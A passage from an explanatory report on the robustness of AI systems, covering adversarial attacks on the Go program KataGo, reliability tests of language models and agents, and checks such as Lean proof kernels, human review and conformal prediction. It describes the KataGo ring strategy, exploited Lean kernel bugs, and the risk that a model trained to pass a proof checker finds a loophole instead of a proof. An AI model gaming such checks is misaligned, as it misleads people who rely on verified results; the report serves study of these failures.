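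The new network could have learned this only from the slight alterations, so they must have contained patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. People cannot see these patterns, but a model that uses them scores higher on an ordinary test. Trying to raise the score can therefore lead a model to rely on features that an attacker can easily change.

### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers in 2019 were far from perfect, so one might have hoped that much stronger systems would not have such weaknesses. The board game Go is a good test because programs had been playing it better than any human for years. Players take turns placing stones and can capture a group of stones by surrounding it.

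*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, though not by playing Go well. In its main strategy, the adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

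Letting KataGo search longer did not solve the problem. A Go program chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. More visits make a program stronger against ordinary opponents, but the adversary could still beat KataGo when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, also learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

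Suppose KataGo wins every ordinary game and loses 97% of games against this strategy. If one opponent in 1,000 uses it, KataGo will still win about 99.9% of its games. If half of them use it, the figure falls to 51.5%. KataGo's past record would become a worse guide to its future results as more people learned the strategy.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how much this helped. An earlier adversary, trained further against the December 2023 version of KataGo, won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The developer added examples of this attack as well. Another adversary, which built a larger and more oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move.

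These figures are lower than the original 97%, and the researchers think the extra training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But the 65% and 56% results come from different attackers and different amounts of search, so the drop between them does not measure steady progress. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary, and most of the new attacks that worked consistently were again variations on the ring.

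This result is discouraging because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games. Developers could hope for few better conditions for finding and repairing a weakness. But the result concerns opponents who search for a weakness, and doesn't show that stronger programs cope worse with ordinary changes in their opponents' style.

### Easy questions, asked 16 times

Language models, which answer questions in text, have become far more accurate since then. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models could answer easy questions correctly every time. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

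Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so one wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail.

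The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but they passed only 85.8% of families on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and passed 92.4% of families. The weakest model passed 18.6%.

A model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. If each answer carried an independent 3% risk of error, a model would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The five best models fell only from about 97% to 86%, so they passed many more families than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows how different patterns of error would affect a model that is wrong 3% of the time.

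| Where the errors fall | Families the model passes |
|---|---|
| Independently, on any answer | 61% |
| On 6% of questions, each wrong half the time, in separate families | 77.5% |
| On 3% of questions, always wrong, in separate families | 88% |
| On 3% of questions, always wrong, filling whole families | 97% |

The average of 85.8% is close to the third row. The last row cannot describe the five best models, because each of them solved every family at least once. Their errors seem to be concentrated on particular questions, which they get wrong often or always, while they answer most others correctly every time. The concentration is even clearer for Astra, which has an error rate of 2.2%. If its errors were independent, it would pass about 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%.

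This pattern is easier to manage than random slips, since a developer can look for what the difficult questions have in common. In this case, about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Faisal reports that 31% of them involved positions, directions or paths, and another 23% involved counting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped much less on images than on text and symbols. An improvement that raises accuracy on one kind of task may therefore do little to reduce errors on another.

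The exam makes the models look worse than everyday use probably would. Its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. A sample of ordinary easy questions would contain many that no current model ever gets wrong. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, though their errors probably cluster too.

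The share of families passed cannot by itself show whether the more accurate models had a more orderly pattern of errors, because it rises with accuracy whatever the pattern. If errors were fully independent, a model that is right 90% of the time would pass 18.5% of families, and one that is right 99% of the time would pass 85%.

Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean that a model consistently produces correct outputs. In this report's terms, their single-attempt score measures reliability over the exam's questions. Their family score also measures stability across repeats of the same question and robustness to the exam's variants.

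### Agents that take actions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which involve searching the web and working with files, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline.

They ran every task five times under the same conditions. Then they had another model reword the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered details such as date formats or data field names. For each kind of change, the robustness score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1.

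To measure consistency, they took p, the share of an agent's five attempts at a task that succeeded, and averaged this quantity over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its score is 1. The other completes every task on three attempts out of five, so its score is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but there are no tasks the second agent completes reliably.

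The main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. This is weaker evidence against a link between accuracy and robustness than it sounds, because the researchers designed their "reliability" score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, to be independent of accuracy. An agent that completed the same 10% of tasks in the same way every time, regardless of phrasing, and correctly predicted that it would fail the others would score very well, even though most people would not call it reliable.

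*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, uses "reliability" even more broadly. It lists consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, it adds whether they can recover from failures and whether people can govern them. A reader who sees that an agent's "reliability" has stagnated should check which of these the writer measured.

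The separate results support a link between accuracy and robustness more strongly than the headline result does. Most of the agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, and many scored near the maximum. Larger models were generally more robust. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, and the agents varied widely in how well they handled them, but the newest models usually did somewhat better.

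The effect of rewording the instructions also depended on the type of task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several models lost a lot on the assistant tasks. The researchers suggest that an airline's system allows only a few sensible actions, so a slight misunderstanding does limited damage, whereas an agent searching the web can start in the wrong direction and build on its first mistake. If they are right, a model that seems robust to wording in one job may be brittle in a less structured one.

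Consistency was the weak point. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and do not always choose the same one. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. The change in order may be harmless if the result is right, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

These comparisons have several limitations. The airline test used only 26 tasks, so each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of an agent's accuracy. The researchers had excluded the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge that marks the results. The models tested also predate GPT-6.2 Astra and the other leaders of Humanity's First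 Exam.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability still needs to be measured separately, even as models improve. It accepts that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but notes that current agents are nowhere near perfect on realistic tasks.

The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply implies. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)², the score it gets when its failures are spread evenly over all the tasks. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, but it is 0.88 at 97% and 0.96 at 99%. A very accurate agent therefore has to be fairly consistent by this measure, even if it still fails sometimes.

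High accuracy sets a minimum for consistency but not for robustness. The consistency score comes from repeating the same tasks under the same conditions, so a model that rarely fails has little room to vary. New conditions can introduce cases that contributed little or nothing to the original score, as the hospital's new scanners did.

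## Trusting the output of a brittle algorithm: checks, certificates and limits on use, 2019 to 2026

A user can have good reason to accept a brittle model's output if something checks the output first. Her belief is then based on both the model and the check. Ferrario and colleagues apply this view to doctors who consult an AI system, assessing the doctor and the system as a single process. How robust the model has to be depends on how good the check is.

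### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics provides the clearest case. A language model may write a convincing proof with a hidden mistake, and may do so more often on unfamiliar problems. But it can also write the proof as code for a proof assistant such as Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows logically, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, short enough for people to audit. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

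Suppose 30% of a model's candidate proofs are sound. The checker accepts all of these, and wrongly accepts one unsound proof in a million. The probability that an accepted proof is sound is then:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.999998

The table shows what happens when the model gets better or worse. In the last column, a human reviewer replaces the checker. The reviewer also accepts every sound proof but fails to reject one unsound proof in five.

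| Sound candidates | Sound among those the checker accepts | Sound among those the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Over 99.9999% | 99% |
| 30% | 99.9998% | 68% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 5% |
| One in a million | 50% | 0.0005% |

If a new kind of problem cuts the share of sound candidate proofs from 30% to 1%, a mathematician who reads only the proofs a checker accepts will need about 30 times as many candidates to get each one, but she can trust an accepted proof almost as much as before. Her belief is also safe in the philosophers' sense, because she could not easily have believed a bad proof even though the model could easily have given her one. The checker's protection is still limited, since any proof it accepts of a false statement is unsound.

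By late 2026, mathematicians were relying on such checks for proofs that nobody could read in full. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's model Claude took 11 days to write a proof of the theorem, which mathematicians already knew to be true, in 13 million lines of Lean. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, was unproven until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, using several independent checkers.

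### What a proof checker leaves open

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and it suits accidental mistakes better than deliberate ones. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to publish an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug, according to skybrian's excerpt from *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

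Running a second checker reduces the risk of accepting a false proof but does not eliminate it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Lean's release notes (2026) confirm that an independent checker, nanoda, did not share the July bug. But nanoda had a different one, so a single false proof could exploit both bugs. In September, Lean's developers closed three more loopholes, which an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models. According to Lean's notes for that release (2026), nanoda had also accepted a false proof based on one of them.

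Only deliberately constructed inputs revealed the September flaws, so those inputs are adversarial examples for the checker. The flaws would hardly ever affect a mathematician checking her own work. They matter more when the proof comes from a model trained to get past the checker, because the model might find a flaw instead of a proof, much as the adversary in Go found KataGo's weakness.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that checking the checker leads to an infinite regress, and that most flaws will go unnoticed among so many proofs. The regress is real, and Durán and Formanek faced it with simulations, but here it leaves much less to take on trust. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, and the checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, isolated from any malicious code in the original files. Someone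 still has to trust the hardware and the proofs about the checkers, but not the reasoning in 17 million lines of code.

A more ordinary problem is that the kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "3/2 = 1.5" into Lean without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which division drops the remainder, so the model proves that 3/2 = 1. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that a statement's conditions may be impossible to meet, which makes it true but empty. For instance, the statement that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square is true only because there are no such primes.

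Somebody therefore has to check that the statement matches the intended claim, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Claude helped write the Lean code and the researchers reviewed the statements themselves. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) uses AI models for this check. They judge each statement four times, after a program removes any comments that might mislead them.

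Using a model as the judge brings back the kind of error that the kernel was meant to exclude. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, though only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's stricter test. If 98.8% of specifications are right, a user who checks nothing else can be at most about 98.8% confident that she has a proof of what she meant, however good the kernel is.

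*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that the ordinary-language explanation that comes with a checked Lean proof can be wrong even when the proof is right, because the translation may have changed the argument. A mathematician could then be right to trust the theorem but misunderstand why it holds.

### From theorems to software

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, while tests cover only a sample. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, for each of 239 entry points, the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 MB. There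 are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked Claude's proofs.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Under those assumptions, the programs cannot crash, however brittle Claude may be. The proofs do not rule out other bugs. For example, a program that ignored its input and stopped at once would never crash, but it would be useless.

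The software beneath a verified program can also contain faults. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed many unusual inputs to a verified file-compression program and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that the program runs on. Google DeepMind addressed part of this problem when it verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the proofs covered the compiled program that a processor executes, rather than the source code that programmers write.

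The hardest part of proving software correct may be working out what to prove. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone first has to specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. It found all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule the software was breaking, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code. Similarly, the Ariane engineers could have correctly proved that their software would never fail at Ariane 4's velocities, but that proof would not have prevented Ariane 5 from breaking up.

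### Human review

A hospital can ask a radiologist to review a model's pneumonia diagnoses, but it cannot check them the way Lean checks a proof, because nobody can formally define what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. If the model is right 95% of the time and the radiologist corrects 80% of its errors without adding any, the error rate falls from 5% to 1%.

This result depends heavily on the model. When model B falls to 54.5% on the even mix of scanners, the same radiologist leaves 9.1% of the diagnoses wrong. She will do worse if the errors come in clusters and she doesn't have time to deal with them all.

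Her 80% may not hold either, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. A hospital can reduce this bias by having the radiologist record her own diagnosis before she sees the model's, but then the model saves her no time.

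Models can also produce more than people can review. By 8 October 2026, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in software and manually reviewed only about 6,000, or 21%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If a model is 95% accurate and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors sees 21% of its outputs, she raises its accuracy to only 95.8%. Anthropic also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to software maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

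Researchers call it "complementarity" when a person and an AI system together make fewer errors than either would alone. Ferrario and colleagues note that a team can achieve this and still be bad at the task. A doctor who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 55% of the time might together be right 65% of the time. Measuring complementarity also requires knowing the correct answers, so a doctor cannot use it to decide about a current patient. Nor can the doctor infer from past success whether the team's advantage will survive a distribution shift.

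### Letting the model abstain

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, and developers can tell the software to give no answer when that probability is low. Suppose a model that correctly diagnoses 950 of 1,000 patients is set to answer for only 800, and gets 792 of those right. The model's wrong diagnoses fall from 50 to eight, but staff have to diagnose the other 200 patients themselves.

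A model's confidence can help users decide when to trust its output only if that confidence is lower where the model is more likely to be wrong. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods of estimating confidence on increasingly altered data. Every method's estimates got worse as the alterations grew, and methods that did well on familiar data did not necessarily do well on altered data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best.

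Abstention could fail with Model B. If the model treats the mark in the corner as a near-certain sign of illness, it will be as confident on scanner Y as on scanner X, and will give a diagnosis for most of the patients it gets wrong instead of abstaining. Blocking every image from an untested scanner would protect these patients better, because that rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

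### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, outputs a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a probability the developer chooses, even if the model's own probabilities are poor.

For a probability of 90%, she could proceed as follows:

1. She collects 999 labelled cases that the model did not learn from.
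2. She gives each case an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. She sorts the scores and notes the 900th smallest.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that.

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally probable. The right diagnosis for the new patient is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, and it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. (Ties can only raise this chance.)

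The guarantee applies to the average over all patients. On the old mix of scanners, 95% coverage could mean 99% on scanner X and only 19% on scanner Y. If the hospital moved to an even mix, coverage would fall to 59%. Conformal prediction therefore provides reliability over a stated range of cases, but not robustness. To correct for a change, the developer has to know what has changed. She can then calibrate each scanner separately, or reweight the old cases to match the new mix, using a method that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019.

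Even without a shift, a doctor can easily misread the guarantee. For a yes-or-no question, a set with both answers always contains the right one but gives her no information. Suppose half of the patients get both answers, and the other half get a single answer that is right 90% of the time. Coverage is then 95%, but a doctor who trusts the single answers will be wrong about one in ten of the patients who get them.

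### Certified margins

A certificate guarantees that a particular output would survive any change up to a stated size. Hornischer's theorem rules out a fixed margin at every input for most useful models, but not a margin for the input at hand. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed how to certify the outputs of large networks with a method called randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and outputs the answer that the network gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p, no change smaller than R can alter the output:

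R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which turns 0.99 into about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in pixel values, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The software has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong.

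On ImageNet, a smoothed network gave a correct answer with a certified margin of 0.5 for 49% of the photographs. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

A margin of 0.5 is very small for some kinds of change. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so brightening all of them by a third of one step on the usual 255-step scale uses up the whole margin. A new scanner would change an image far more than that. Researchers can certify robustness to other kinds of change, but they have to specify each one. In 2021, Linyi Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This covers only rotations of the photograph itself, so it doesn't extend to a photograph of a bus lying on its side.

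A certificate can also apply to a wrong answer. If model B misdiagnoses a patient because of the mark in the corner, the certificate guarantees only that a little noise will not change the diagnosis.

### Restricting use to tested conditions

The hospital could use model B only on images from scanner X, where its diagnoses would be right 99.5% of the time. Software can enforce this rule if each image file records which scanner produced it. A rule such as "use only on patients like those in the test" is much harder to enforce, because no field in the file records whether a virus has mutated or a new clinic has started to refer sicker patients.

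Someone therefore has to watch for changes, and small ones take a long time to notice. Suppose the staff double-check two images a day. If model B starts to get 90.5% of images wrong, they will probably notice on the first day. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, they will need about three months to check the roughly 150 to 200 images that give them a good chance of telling the rise from bad luck. During that time, the hospital will believe it is using the model under the conditions in which it was tested.

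The model itself may change without the user's knowledge, for example if the company providing it online switches to a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that produces a cryptographic proof that one specific language model generated a given reply. A user can check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) in about 17 seconds, but producing the proof took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. A hospital could use the proof to confirm that it was still using the model it had tested, but not to check whether its patients were still like those in the test.

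### Choosing a check

A proof checker is the best choice where people can state exactly what would make an output right, as they can for a theorem or a program that must not crash. They should then spend their time making sure that statement is correct. Human review suits outputs whose errors are easy to see, if the reviewers can keep up.

Certificates suit cases where an attacker can make small changes to the pixels and nobody can secure the images. Conformal prediction suits stable, high-volume tasks such as routine screening, where average performance matters and staff can recalibrate the system regularly. Abstention suits places where somebody else can take the cases the model declines, which was difficult to arrange at the clinics in Thailand.

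Restricting the hospital's model B to scanner X is the most useful single measure. Adding a radiologist who catches 80% of errors would then reduce the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, as long as she is no worse at spotting the remaining errors than others. Adding a confidence threshold to conformal prediction may achieve much less, because both rely on the same probabilities and can fail on the same patients.
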